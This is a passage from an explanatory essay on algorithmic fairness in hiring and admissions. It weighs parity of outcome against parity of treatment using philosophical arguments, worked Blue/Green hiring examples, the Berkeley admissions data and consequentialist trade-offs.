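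Each test can go wrong when its worldview is false. In the example of the biased examiners, the certificate rule satisfies equalized odds if we mistake the certificate for proof of qualification, but it creates a 12-point gap between equally skilled groups. Suppose instead that 60% of Blues and 30% of Greens really are qualified. Yeom and Tschantz prove that a rule with equal selection rates can then be right about at most 85% of applicants (1 − ½ × 0.30). An employer could reach 85% by hiring all 600 qualified Blues and 600 Greens, half of them unqualified.

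Neither worldview is likely to be exactly true, so Yeom and Tschantz also define intermediate ones, in which a fraction α of the recorded gap is real. Selection rates may then differ by up to α times the recorded gap. If 60% of Blues and 30% of Greens would do well according to the records, and a third of that difference is real, the limit is 10 points. The certificate rule, with a gap of 12 points, narrowly fails. The two sides therefore disagree about the value of α, which they cannot work out from the records alone because the amount of bias in them is unknown.

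### Compounding injustice

Even a flawless test may find fewer skills among Greens, for example because the state gave their schools less money. Yeom and Tschantz consider this a real difference, which can justify a gap in hiring. Hellman (2020) argues in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* that the employer still has a moral reason to hesitate.

Hellman argues that people compound an injustice when they take it, or its immediate effects, as their reason for an action that deepens the harm to the victim. Her clearest example is a life insurer that charges a woman more because domestic abuse has made her more likely to die. The insurer did not abuse her, but its price adds a financial cost to the abuse. In another example, Aliyah lacks the skills employers want because an unjust distribution of resources left her with a poor school. An employer who turns her down is responding to her skills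 and may know nothing about her school. Hellman thinks the employer still bears some responsibility, because it chooses its criteria and their weights knowing that some people's schooling was unjust.

US courts have accepted a similar idea. In 1969 a federal appeals court prohibited a seniority system that effectively kept African Americans out of a company's better-paid jobs. Hellman (2017) uses this case in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* to revive an old explanation of why neutral rules can wrong people.

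Better data may not help. In another of Hellman's examples, employers have discriminated against Darnell, so his salary is low. A lender tries to avoid penalising him for this by replacing salary with credit history, health and marital status. But discrimination may have damaged his credit and his health, and a low salary may have made him less likely to marry.

Employers also have good reasons to prefer skilled applicants, and Hellman accepts that these may often prevail. Her principle may help only candidates who fall just short of their competitors. She answers the objection that an employer seldom knows why an applicant lacks a skill by saying that the employer should act on the best evidence it has, and that her principle gives it a weaker reason when injustice is a less likely cause.

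Her argument also concerns people who have suffered an injustice, who may not be the same people as the members of a disadvantaged group. Suppose that 400 of the 700 uncertified Greens and 100 of the 400 uncertified Blues went to schools that the state unjustly underfunded. An employer could hire 25% of these 500 people, 10% of the other uncertified applicants and about 42% of those with certificates. It would fill the same 560 posts, and the gap in hiring rates between Blues and Greens would shrink from 12 points to 5.

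If the employer instead ignored the effects of bad schooling entirely, it would give applicants from the underfunded schools the same chance as applicants with certificates, about 36%. Selection rates would then be 28% for both groups. The rates would be equal because the injustice in the example accounts for the whole difference between the groups, since 700 people in each group either have a certificate or went to an underfunded school. If the injustice accounted for only part of the difference, a gap in selection rates would remain.

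In both versions the employer treats Blues and Greens from the same kind of school alike, so it satisfies parity of treatment if schooling is a permitted variable. Hellman's argument is therefore at least as much about what an employer should consider as about how many people it should hire from each group.

### Jobs as gateways

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, argues that an inequality that follows race or sex does more future damage than an equally large inequality that does not. When a visible trait is correlated with lower average skills, employers have an incentive to use it as a shortcut for judging applicants. People who expect rejection then have less reason to acquire skills, which confirms the employers' belief. Segregation makes this worse, because people depend on friends and neighbours for access to opportunities.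 Stigma also makes it worse, because the public has less sympathy for a stigmatised group and does less to help it.

An employer who accurately selects the best applicants in such a society will help reproduce the pattern. Eidelson says his objection would apply even to an omniscient employer who chose exactly the people who would perform best, if those people were disproportionately white and male.

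Eidelson's objection comes closer than Hellman's argument to a case for parity of outcome, since it concerns each group's share of opportunities. It also does not depend on how the inequality began. It would still apply if Greens had fewer certificates through bad luck alone, while Hellman leaves open whether there is a similar reason to avoid compounding misfortune.

However, the argument depends on what equal hiring would achieve. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn in *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of their textbook, that equal decisions now do not always lead to equality later. One employer with 560 posts can also do little about a society-wide pattern. The argument is stronger for a policy that covers many employers, and for jobs that give access to many others. The legal scholar Joseph Fishkin calls such positions bottlenecks, narrow places people have to pass through to reach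 many of the things they value.

### Goods owed to everyone

Some goods should not depend on merit. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (Binns, 2018), a survey of political philosophy for computer scientists, contrasts voting with employment. Many people would object to a test for voters even if everyone had an equal opportunity to take it, yet they accept tests for job applicants. Binns connects this difference to Michael Walzer's idea of "spheres of justice", in which different goods call for different principles. Airport searches may be closer to voting than to employment, because searching some groups more than others can damage social solidarity.

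Public schools that admit children by lottery also fit this description. But if merit is irrelevant, every individual should have the same chance, and equal selection rates for groups are only a consequence of that. Binns places jobs in a different sphere, where choosing the most qualified applicant can be fair. This argument supports equal hiring rates only for unusual jobs, such as a publicly funded traineeship meant for complete beginners.

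### When does injustice call for equal rates?

In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021) examine whether a general rule could determine when equal selection rates are morally required. They read Friedler and colleagues as saying that a decision-maker should equalise rates if and only if the groups have the same abilities and the measurements are biased. In their view, this leaves out everything that happens between birth and the job application. They therefore add innate potential to the framework and use the term "life's bias" for whatever leads people with the same potential to develop different abilities.

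In their hiring example, two groups are born with the same potential to become good salespeople. One group has less money, so its members more often have to take odd jobs while others do unpaid internships. By the time they apply, they really are less qualified. Their lending example, taken from a later paper by Binns, shows how either kind of bias could explain the same records. Women may have worse repayment histories because lenders allowed men to pay late, which is a bias in measurement. Or women may more often be single parents, which makes repayment harder and is a case of life's bias. The women are not responsible for the difference in either case.

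Hertweck and colleagues do not assume that all life's bias is unjust. Parents who read bedtime stories may raise their children's measured intelligence, and the habit may be more common in some cultures. Luck egalitarians, who think that inequalities are unjust unless people are responsible for them, would object to the resulting advantage, but other philosophers see nothing unjust in it. Hertweck and colleagues therefore state the rule as follows:

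Selection rates should be equal across groups if and only if the groups have the same innate potential and either the measurements are biased or unjust life circumstances have led the groups to develop that potential unequally.

Two people could agree on every fact about a case and still disagree about whether this rule requires equal rates, because they have different theories of justice.

Hertweck and colleagues then reject the rule with two counterexamples. In the first, unjust discrimination forces many mothers in one group to live near polluting factories, so more of their babies develop a severe disorder. Treatment before birth prevents the disorder but causes migraines about once a month. Doctors can predict perfectly which babies will need it, and they treat more babies from the polluted area. The rule requires equal treatment rates, which would benefit nobody because doctors would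 have to either deny treatment to someone who needs it or give migraines to someone who does not need treatment.

The second counterexample concerns drones that rescue people from a flood. A drone saves more lives in the crowded city, where most of one group lives, than in the suburbs, where most of the other group does. If the operators maximise the number of lives saved, people in the city group may be ten times as likely to be rescued. Hertweck and colleagues think fairness favours more equal chances, even if no injustice led the groups to live apart, because everyone needs rescue equally. They would accept a compromise between equal chances and the number of lives saved, and concede that this example is less robust than the first.

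The medical example shows that the general rule is false, but it only slightly weakens the case for equal hiring rates. The example works because no patient would prefer a different decision, whereas a rejected applicant usually wanted the job. Hertweck and colleagues conclude that knowing the causes of a difference between groups is not enough to decide whether selection rates should be equal. We also have to ask who gains and who loses from each decision.

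### Fair equality of opportunity

Political philosophers discuss many of these questions in terms of equality of opportunity, and *Relative notions of fairness* describes three versions of the idea. On a narrow view, decision-makers should treat people alike if they are similar now, which is the principle behind parity of treatment. On a broad view, society should be organised so that people with similar ability and ambition can achieve similar success, whether they were born rich or poor. John Rawls developed this view as "fair equality of opportunity". On a middle view, universities and employers should discount differences between applicants that past injustice caused.

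Rawls's principle applies to basic institutions such as the school system, so it does not directly determine how many Greens an employer should hire. To connect it with parity of outcome, one has to assume that individual differences in ability and ambition average out across large groups. Groups with equal opportunities should then have roughly equal outcomes, and a large gap suggests that their opportunities were unequal. An employer could still reply that the government, rather than employers, should fix the schools.

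The reply has some merit, because someone has to pay. Taxpayers do on the broad view, and the employer does on the middle view. The employer may never recover what it spends if the people it trains leave for other firms. The middle view also sets no obvious limit on what an employer should discount. *Relative notions of fairness* points out that, taken to its logical conclusion, this view could require a bank to make a large loan to someone who cannot repay it.

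The economist John Roemer asks "when the competition starts", meaning the point in life from which we are responsible for how we compare with others. It may seem unfair to hold worse schooling against an 18-year-old looking for a first job. Differences in schooling matter less for a senior post whose applicants have had 20 years to show what they can do, provided the competition during those years was fair. The argument for discounting these differences, and so for equal selection rates, is therefore stronger for entry-level jobs.

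Luck egalitarianism is harder to reconcile with a comparison of groups, because it would compensate a Blue from a poor family but not a Green who had every advantage. It can also be unfair to leave people to bear the consequences of their choices. Binns cites Elizabeth Anderson's objection that luck egalitarians would not compensate people who chose to care for dependants instead of earning a wage. An employer who penalises gaps in a CV puts carers at a similar disadvantage.

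### Would a perfect predictor be unfair?

An employer who knew which applicants would do the job well, and hired exactly those applicants, would fail parity of outcome whenever the groups' base rates differed. It seems strange for a fairness test to fail an employer whose predictions were perfect.

Supporters who base their case on measurement error can easily answer the objection that requiring equal selection rates could rule out a perfect predictor. They believe the groups are equally qualified, so a perfect predictor would select them at equal rates. If the base rates really do differ, supporters need to argue instead that accuracy is not all that matters. Hellman and Eidelson both give reasons to think so, though neither says that accuracy is worthless.

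That answer is convincing when the gap is modest and the employer could teach the missing skills, but much less so when the job requires physical strength. Yeom and Tschantz use such jobs as an example of where equal rates for men and women could make predictions useless. Less accurate hiring then harms customers and colleagues as well as the employer.

### Careless hiring

Parity of outcome allows employers to hire the "wrong" members of a group, which Dwork and colleagues want to prevent. Those workers' poor performance can then become an excuse for discriminating against the group. Suppose that 80% of certified workers and 40% of uncertified workers do the job well, whatever their group. An employer hires 280 certified Blues and 280 uncertified Greens. Both groups have a selection rate of 28%, but in the personnel records, 80% of the Blues and only 40% of the Greens will be good at their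 jobs. Anyone who looks at those records without the certificates will conclude that Greens make worse workers, which can start the self-confirming stereotypes that worry Eidelson.

Yeom and Tschantz give a more extreme case. Half of each group is qualified, and a rule selects all the qualified members of one group and all the unqualified members of the other. Selection rates are equal, but every decision about the second group is wrong.

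A supporter can reply that equal selection rates may be necessary for fairness but not sufficient. A second requirement, to choose the best candidates within each group, would rule out careless hiring. In the example, the employer could fill all 560 posts with certificate holders, 280 from each group, and both groups would then do equally well at work. But the difference in treatment would grow, since a certified Green would have a 93% chance of a job and a certified Blue a 47% chance. The reply therefore answers the objection about stereotypes but strengthens the certified Blue's complaint.

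### Levelling down

The employer could also equalise the rates without helping anyone. Starting from the certificate rule, it could turn away 120 of the Blues it was going to hire and leave their posts empty. It would then hire 22% of each group, and no Green would be better off. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. Binns gives an example from criminal justice. If men reoffend more often than women, a system that must give both sexes the same results could do so by keeping women in prison longer.

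This is less of a problem in ordinary hiring, because the number of posts is usually fixed, so an employer who hires fewer Blues will hire more Greens. It matters more where the numbers can change, as with loans or invitations to interview. A regulator could require the lender or employer to equalise rates by raising the lower one. The main arguments for parity of outcome also give little support to levelling down. For example, rejecting more Blues would not help Aliyah or correct a biased exam.

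### Which groups, and which applicants?

Equal selection rates for Blues and Greens do not guarantee equal rates for men and women, or for Greens from two different towns. If rates had to be equal across every possible group, each applicant could count as a group of one, and only a lottery would meet the requirement.

Supporters therefore need a reason for choosing some groups over others. *Relative notions of fairness* suggests looking at the lines along which a society has long been divided. If one employer rejected left-handed people, the decision would be arbitrary, but they could find work elsewhere. If employers, landlords and lenders everywhere rejected them, left-handedness would deserve the same concern as race. Children also usually share their parents' race, so racial disadvantage can build up over generations. This answer suits Eidelson's argument well but the argument from measurement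 less well, because a biased exam is just as inaccurate when the people it harms belong to a group with no history of disadvantage.

The result also depends on who counts as an applicant. Suppose the employer discourages Greens from applying, so that only a random 500 of the 1,000 do. If it hires 28% of them, the selection rates are still equal, but 140 Greens get jobs instead of 280. *Relative notions of fairness* makes this point about statistical criteria in general, and parity of treatment has the same weakness. To catch such an employer, an auditor would have to compare its hires with the people who could have applied, and someone would have to decide who those people were.

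### Goal, binding rule or warning sign

Most of these objections are to parity of outcome as a binding rule, which forbids an employer to hire from different groups at unequal rates, whatever the reason. Of the four grounds, only the claim that merit is irrelevant directly supports such a rule. Strong evidence that a test is biased might support it until the employer finds a better test.

An employer can instead adopt equal rates as a goal and weigh it against others, such as the quality of the work. This suits Eidelson's argument, because each step towards equal rates may do some good even if the employer never reaches them. Hellman's argument also requires weighing, but it gives the employer a reason to reconsider how it treats particular applicants, and more equal rates are a likely side effect.

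Unequal rates can also be a warning sign. Yeom and Tschantz use their tests this way and deliberately offer no method for making a model pass, because they think adjusting its output until the numbers match would leave the cause of the gap in place. A gap should lead to an investigation, which might find a faulty algorithm, misleading records or a need for better information about applicants. An employer who noticed the 12-point gap in the certificate rule could check whether the examiners were failing skilled Greens, and whether new staff could learn on the job what the certificate covers.

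A gap in selection rates is a useful warning sign only while employers have no incentive to suppress it. According to Hertweck and colleagues, vendors of hiring software already treat a US rule of thumb about selection rates as a hard constraint.

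## The case for judging a rule by its consequences

An employer who treats unequal selection rates only as a warning sign still has to decide what to do about them. One method is to work out who would be better or worse off under each possible rule, then choose the rule with the best results overall. This approach is consequentialist, meaning it judges actions by their outcomes. Parity of treatment and parity of outcome may both help produce good results, but under this approach an employer need not maintain either one if they could do more good without it.

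*Learning to be Fair* (2021) calls the dominant approach to algorithmic fairness deontological, because it judges decisions by universal rules, such as equal error rates, rather than by their consequences. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, complain that researchers have worked hard to define and measure fair outcomes but have given less attention to the ethics behind the definitions.

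### Merit and profit

In *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, the economist Maximilian Kasy (2024) argues that most definitions of fairness serve the wrong party. He imagines a company that promotes the employees who an algorithm predicts will add most to its profits. It passes over two Black employees, Lakisha and Jamal, because the algorithm predicts that she is more likely to have children and he is more likely to have to care for elderly relatives. An economist testifies that the system is unbiased because it maximises profits as intended. In a second example, a university uses different cut-offs for different groups to correct for the underrepresentation of minority students. An auditor calls this biased because applicants with the same predicted grades do not have the same chance of admission.

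In Kasy's view, both experts have measured only how far a decision-maker departs from its own objective. They accept any inequality that differences in merit can explain, meaning differences in how much people contribute to that objective. Kasy would instead ask how the decisions affect the welfare of the people subject to them, usually giving more weight to those who are worse off.

Parity of treatment is open to this criticism when the permitted variables are whatever predicts profit. If they include availability outside regular hours, the company can pass over everyone with caring duties and still satisfy parity of treatment. The criticism is weaker when someone other than the employer chooses the variables, or when they are chosen for a reason other than profit, such as need.

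Kasy makes an exception for parity of outcome, which does not rely on merit as a justification. But he does not think it is the right goal either. If Greens start out worse off than Blues, hiring both groups at the same rate will leave Greens still worse off. Equal welfare would require hiring Greens at a higher rate.

He also proves that an employer whose profits are close to the theoretical maximum must be close to satisfying equalized odds. However, that maximum is what an employer would earn by knowing in advance who will do the job well. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (Patty and Penn, 2022) gives an example of an employer without this knowledge. Half of the men and half of the women are qualified. Among men, 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified pass a test, while among women 60% and 40% do. A man who passes therefore has an 80% chance of being qualified,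 and a woman who passes has a 60% chance. If a bad hire costs the employer twice what a good hire brings in, it should hire only people with at least a two-thirds chance of being qualified, so it hires every man who passes and no women. This is the most profitable rule given what the employer knows, yet it fails equalized odds and both parities. Profit and fairness coincide only when prediction is nearly perfect, although Kasy's objection to rewarding merit does not depend on the proof.

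### Who benefits from a diabetes test?

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, argue that blindness, equal selection rates and equal error rates can each harm disadvantaged groups, and sometimes everyone. Their main example is screening for type 2 diabetes. Screening has drawbacks, such as time off work, and research suggests that it typically benefits patients whose risk of diabetes is above 1.5%. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used survey data on 18,000 Americans to estimate risks and compare screening policies.

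A blind model, which used age and body mass index but not race, underestimated the risk of diabetes for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for White patients. Asian patients with an estimated risk of 1.15% had an actual rate of nearly 2%, so following the model would wrongly leave them unscreened. Nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a test they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of White patients would have a test whose expected harm outweighed its expected benefit.

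A model that includes race corrects these errors, but a single cut-off of 1.5% then produces unequal screening rates: 76% of White patients, 88% of Black patients, 90% of Hispanic patients and 93% of Asian patients. To screen 85% of every group, doctors would have to lower the cut-off for White patients to about 1% and raise it for Asian patients to about 2.5%. They would then test some White patients who were better off without it and fail to test some Asian patients who needed it.

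Equalising error rates would also harm some patients in each group. With the single cut-off, doctors would miss 1.7% of White patients who have diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian patients who do. They could make both figures 0.7% by using cut-offs of 0.9% for White patients and 2.5% for Asian patients.

The example is persuasive partly because Chohlas-Wood and colleagues treat the number of tests as unlimited, so testing one patient doesn't deprive another of a test. The doctor also wants what is best for each patient. Jobs, however, are scarce, so changing a hiring rule usually helps some applicants by harming others.

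### What it costs to equalise hiring

Suppose that 80% of certified workers and 20% of uncertified workers succeed in the job, whether they are Blue or Green. An employer with 560 posts can expect the following results.

| Rule | Certified hires | Expected successes | Blues hired | Greens hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate rule | 450 | 382 | 34% | 22% |
| Equalised rule | 450 | 382 | 28% | 28% |
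| Lottery | 252 | 263 | 28% | 28% |
| Certified only, at random | 560 | 448 | 37% | 19% |
| Certified only, equal numbers | 560 | 448 | 28% | 28% |
| Certified only, Greens first | 560 | 448 | 26% | 30% |

The employer loses nothing by replacing the certificate rule with the equalised rule, because it still hires the same number of certified people, but certified Blues lose 60 posts to certified Greens.

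Once the employer runs out of certified Greens, hiring equal numbers from each group reduces its expected successes. Suppose it has 900 posts and would otherwise hire all 900 certified applicants, for 720 expected successes. If it hires 450 people from each group instead, it has to replace 150 certified Blues with 150 uncertified Greens. Expected successes fall to 630, because the 750 certified workers produce 600 and the 150 uncertified workers produce 30. With 600 posts or fewer, it can hire equal numbers from each group without hiring anyone uncertified.

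To judge these changes by their consequences, we also need to know what a job is worth to each person. Suppose a job is worth 1 unit to a Blue and g units to a Green, who has fewer alternatives. Suppose also that each success is worth s units to the employer and its customers. Equalising the 560 posts changes total welfare by 60 × (g − 1), which is positive whenever a job is worth more to a Green than to a Blue. Equalising the 900 posts changes it by 150 × (g − 1) − 90s, which is positive only if g is greater than 1 + 0.6s.

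This reasoning gives no special importance to equal rates. If g is even slightly above 1, the best way to fill the 560 posts is to hire all 300 certified Greens before any Blues. This allocation, shown in the last row of the table, satisfies neither parity. Using one value of g for all Greens is also crude. Kasy's approach weights each person by how well off they are, so a poor Blue would count for more than a rich Green.

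### The trade-off between parity and performance

*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) studies the Pareto frontier, the set of rules that offer the best available combinations of usefulness to the decision-maker and fairness between groups. An employer whose rule is on the frontier can improve one only by giving up some of the other. With 560 posts, the certificate rule is well short of the frontier, so the employer can improve both. Hiring 280 certified applicants from each group would raise expected successes from 382 to 448 and close the gap in selection rates.

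Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, questions whether fairness generally reduces accuracy, partly because there are often many equally accurate models, some of which treat groups more equally than others. The certificate rule and the equalised rule, for example, both produce 382 expected successes.

His other reason is that accuracy depends on what a model predicts. Nobody has data on which applicants would be good employees, so designers often predict how closely an applicant resembles people the company hired before. A model can do that accurately while repeating the company's past prejudices. Suppose the 20% success rate for uncertified workers came from supervisors who marked Greens down, and half of uncertified Greens would really succeed. Equalising the 900 posts would then mean 45 fewer successes, not 90. Cofone shows that a measured loss may not be real,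 but if the 20% figure is correct, equalising the posts does mean 90 fewer successes.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also describe a trade-off that better measurement would not remove. In their simulation, a city has $10,000 to spend on rides to court for people who might otherwise miss a hearing and risk jail. Half of the people with hearings are Black, and Black residents live farther from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. If the city maximises attendance, it gives about 30% of the rides to Black residents and gets 730 additional people to court. If it gives them half of the rides, it gets 710. Equal shares therefore mean 20 fewer appearances, and reasonable people can disagree about whether that is too many.

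### When every decision-maker would prefer another rule

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, prove that some popular constraints usually lead to rules that nobody in a broad class of decision-makers would choose. The constraints involve cause and effect. For example, a college might have to admit equal shares of each race among applicants who would graduate if it admitted them, or it might have to prevent race from influencing its decisions through test scores. The theorem has three main conditions, as well as some technical ones that exclude degenerate cases:

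- The college can admit only a limited share of its applicants.
- The decision-makers agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on how to rank the applicants within each group. They may disagree about how much diversity matters.
- The value of admitting an applicant varies continuously, so no large block of applicants is tied.

Under these conditions, for almost every possible population of applicants, any rule that satisfies one of the constraints has a feasible alternative that every decision-maker in the class would prefer. In a simulation of 100,000 applicants, the alternatives produced both more graduates and a more diverse student body.

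The proof for the first constraint shows why. If there is no alternative that everyone would prefer, the college must be using a single cut-off for each group. Suppose it wants equal admission rates among the applicants who would graduate. This requirement ties one group's cut-off to the other's, and the limit on places then fixes both. But the constraint also requires equal rates among applicants who would not graduate. With both cut-offs fixed, this second equality can hold only by coincidence, and a small change in the population would almost always break it.

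A constraint on the influence of race can be even more restrictive. In the simulation, the college sees only race and a test score, and changing an applicant's race could have led to any other score. The constraint requires each applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance that the same person would have had as a member of the other group. For the applicant with the best chance, the average can be that high only if everyone in the other group has the same chance. Applying the constraint to the remaining applicants gives them that chance too, so the college admits students by lottery. This would not happen if changing race moved everyone's score by the same number of points, but Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are rare.

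The theorem does not cover parity of outcome, because equal admission rates require only one equality, which a college can satisfy by choosing a cut-off for each group. It also does not apply to the Blue and Green employer, because a certificate divides applicants into two large blocks, with everyone in a block tied. One weaker causal constraint, which compares only rejected applicants, is another exception, though it too leads to inferior rules in some common cases. The class of decision-makers also leaves out anyone who values a constraint for its own sake. The theorem shows what such people give up by keeping the constraint, but does not prove that keeping it is wrong.

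### How hiring rules change skills

So far the number of certified Greens has been fixed, but a hiring rule can affect how many people think a certificate is worth getting. Coate and Loury (1993) study this in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, using a model in which two groups, B and W, start with the same abilities. Workers decide whether to pay for training, which costs some people more than others. Employers then see each worker's group and an imperfect test result, and decide who gets the better of two jobs, which only trained workers can do well.

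The following numbers fit the conditions of one of their examples. The better job is worth 0.7 to a worker, and the cost of training is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across workers. Trained workers pass the test 70% of the time, untrained workers fail it 80% of the time, and all other results are unclear. An employer gains 2 from giving the better job to a trained worker and loses 3 from giving it to an untrained one, so it gives a worker the job only if the chance that the worker is trained is at least 60%.

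Suppose employers give W's, but not B's, the benefit of the doubt when the result is unclear. Training raises a W's chance of the better job from 20% to 100%, which is worth 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so 56% of W's train. It raises a B's chance only from 0% to 70%, which is worth 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so 49% of B's train. A W with an unclear result then has a 66% chance of being trained, and a B has a 59% chance. This difference seems to justify the employers' different treatment of the two groups, although that treatment caused it. B's get the better job 34% of the time and W's 65% of the time.

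Coate and Loury then require employers to place both groups in the better job at the same rate, which is parity of outcome. If B's are only 5% of workers, the cheapest way to comply is to leave the treatment of W's unchanged and promote more B's. Employers promote B's with unclear test results and some who fail. An untrained B now has a good chance of promotion, so B's gain less from training. The process settles when employers promote about 21% of the B's who fail. An untrained B then has a 37% chance of the better job, and only 44% of B's train. B's have gained many better jobs, but employers have more reason than before to think them less skilled. If the government withdrew the requirement, employers would go back to rejecting B's with unclear results.

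Small changes in the numbers can reverse this result. If the better job is worth 0.6 instead of 0.7, and employers gain 9 from a good placement for every 10 they lose on a bad one, 48% of W's and 42% of B's train at first. Under the same requirement, the share of B's who train rises gradually to 48%. Employers then have no reason to treat the groups differently, and the government can withdraw the requirement without undoing the gains. As a rough guide, Coate and Loury suggest that preferences will remove a stereotype if the test reveals little about who has trained, or if training is a poor investment for the average worker even when the incentives are strongest.

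They expect policies that reward workers directly for advancing to be more reliable, because these do not encourage employers to lower their standards. Subsidies to employers may also work. *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab* (Dianat, Echenique and Yariv, 2018) reports laboratory experiments that created discrimination between groups of workers and then paid firms for hiring members of the group they had been avoiding. The subsidies practically eliminated discrimination, and their size and duration made little difference. But firms offered a subsidy can still decline to hire someone, so the experiments do not show what a strict requirement of equal rates would do.

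Coate and Loury's model makes it harder to defend either parity without looking at its effects. Eidelson's hope that more equal hiring will break a pattern of inequality is justified in the second example but not in the first. If employers treated B's and W's with the same test result alike, both groups would have the same reason to train. But Coate and Loury doubt that a regulator could enforce this, because outsiders rarely see everything an employer knows about a worker.

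### Whose welfare, and how much does it count?

Consequentialists face disagreements much like those about fairness. As Kasy explains, anyone measuring social welfare has to decide whose lives to include, what makes a life go well and how much to favour the worse off. Including the employer's profits requires another weight. In the Blue and Green example, two people could accept every number in the table and still disagree about equalising the 900 posts if one thinks g is 1.2 and the other thinks 2.

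Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 144 Americans how they would distribute the rides to court. The most common choice was to give each group rides in proportion to its share of the population, but many wanted to give Black residents more than that, and only 19% chose the option that kept the most people out of jail. A poll can show how widely opinions differ, but averaging the answers does not show which opinion is right.

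Card and Smith accept that consequentialism may not give a practical way to choose, because of uncertainty, subjectivity and the difficulty of adding up different people's interests. A simple rule can then be useful even to a consequentialist. An employer that sets its own g and s can justify almost any hiring decision, whereas an auditor can check selection rates from the records. This is a good reason to keep a rule that works well on average, but not where it clearly does harm, as equal screening rates would in the diabetes example.

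### Rights against beneficial trades

A more basic objection is that people have rights that a gain in total welfare cannot override. If jobs are worth more to Greens, the equalised rule raises total welfare, but a certified Blue still has grounds to object to losing a chance because of their group.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that someone might likewise think it inherently wrong to base a medical decision on race. But the objection has less force there, because blindness is supposed to protect people like the Asian patient who would miss a useful test. A doctor could ask whether the patient wants race to count, and many patients would probably agree, whereas the certified Blue would not. Opponents of using race in medicine also worry that it encourages false beliefs about innate differences between races. A consequentialist has to weigh that effect too, even though it is much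 harder to measure than missed diagnoses.

*Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) proposes a compromise. A policymaker first rejects any policy if another would make one group better off without making the other worse off, then chooses the least unfair of those that remain. An employer using this method could not level down by leaving posts empty, since filling them would help Blues without harming Greens. The employer could still choose the equalised rule, because with 560 posts to fill, giving one group more jobs would mean giving the other fewer. The method protects each group from losses that help no one, but it does not entitle a certified Blue to the same treatment as a certified Green.

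## Which differences between applicants a decision may use

A certified Blue who objects to the equalised rule compares their chances with those of a certified Green. This comparison assumes that only the certificate may affect hiring. The same hiring decisions could pass or fail a test of parity of treatment depending on which variables are permitted, and the employer's records rarely show which variables should be.

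### Should department have counted at Berkeley?

In 1973, Berkeley's graduate programmes admitted 44% of men who applied and 35% of women, but admissions within departments slightly favoured women. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) gives figures for the six largest departments.

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
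| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 60% | 68% | 520 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |

Together these six departments admitted about 44% of the men and 30% of the women. But four of them admitted women at a higher rate than men, and the other two favoured men by only three or four percentage points. The overall rates differ because half of the men, but only 7% of the women, applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants.

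Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, calculated that the overall admission rates would have been 39% for men and 43% for women if both had applied to the six departments in the same proportions. Without department A, both averages come to about 33%, so these figures are weak evidence of a general preference for women.

There is a good case for letting a decision use the department an applicant chose. Each department selected its own students, so the committee in department F could not admit a woman who had applied to department C. Bickel and his co-authors concluded that the committees were generally fair, and that upbringing and schooling had steered women towards fields that were more crowded and less well funded.

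Barocas and colleagues reply that the data cannot show why women applied where they did. Some departments may have been unwelcoming to women, had a reputation for treating them badly, or advertised in a way that put them off. If so, a comparison within departments would leave out the effect of the university's own conduct.

An admissions committee can choose only among the people who apply to its department, so someone judging the committee should compare applicants within that department. This comparison is less suitable for judging the whole university, because the university can influence how departments recruit and how many places each can offer.

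Comparing men and women within each department may also not be enough, because the records contain no measure of how well qualified the applicants were. Barocas and colleagues suggest that the women who applied to engineering schools in 1973 may have been better qualified than the men. Suppose a department has 100 applicants of each sex, of whom 40 men and 60 women are strong, and it admits 40 men and 40 women. The admission rates are equal, but the department could be admitting every strong man and rejecting a third of the strong women.

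### When the list permits too much

Suppose that 95% of Blues live in the west of a city and 95% of Greens in the east, whether or not they have certificates. An employer hires every certified applicant from the west and nobody else. If the decision may use both certificate and neighbourhood, the employer satisfies parity of treatment perfectly. It hires all 15 certified Greens in the west and rejects all 30 certified Blues in the east. Yet it hires 570 of the 600 certified Blues (95%) and 15 of the 300 certified Greens (5%).

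A blind rule automatically meets the requirement whenever the list contains everything the rule uses. Ritov and colleagues therefore call the requirement "vacuous" when the list includes proxies such as a postcode. The reader who suggested "allowable variables" in the online discussion of Edwards and Storkey's paper raised the same worry, noting that a file that omits an applicant's race might still record their parents' race.

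Lenders in the United States once refused mortgages to people in many mostly Black neighbourhoods, a practice called redlining. Comparing Black and white applicants within each neighbourhood could miss this discrimination completely. Barocas and colleagues warn against holding fixed the mechanism by which someone discriminates. They give the example of an employer who demands more education than a job needs because one group has less of it.

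However, a longer list can also make the test harder to pass. The employer that weighed postcodes differently for Blues and Greens hired half of the certified applicants in each group, so it had parity given the certificate. It failed the test once postcode was added to the list, because it hired 60% of certified northern Blues and 90% of certified northern Greens.

### Too few controls and too many

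Statisticians usually look for discrimination with a regression, which estimates how much a person's group affects their chance of a given decision when other variables, called controls, are held constant. Leaving out a legitimate reason for the decision can distort this estimate, an error called omitted-variable bias. For example, the 12-point gap between Blues and Greens under the certificate rule does not measure unequal treatment, because it does not account for who has the certificate. Included-variable bias is the opposite error, in which controlling for a variable that should not count hides part of the disparity. If an employer hired only from the west, for example, a regression that controlled for neighbourhood would not detect the resulting disparity between groups.

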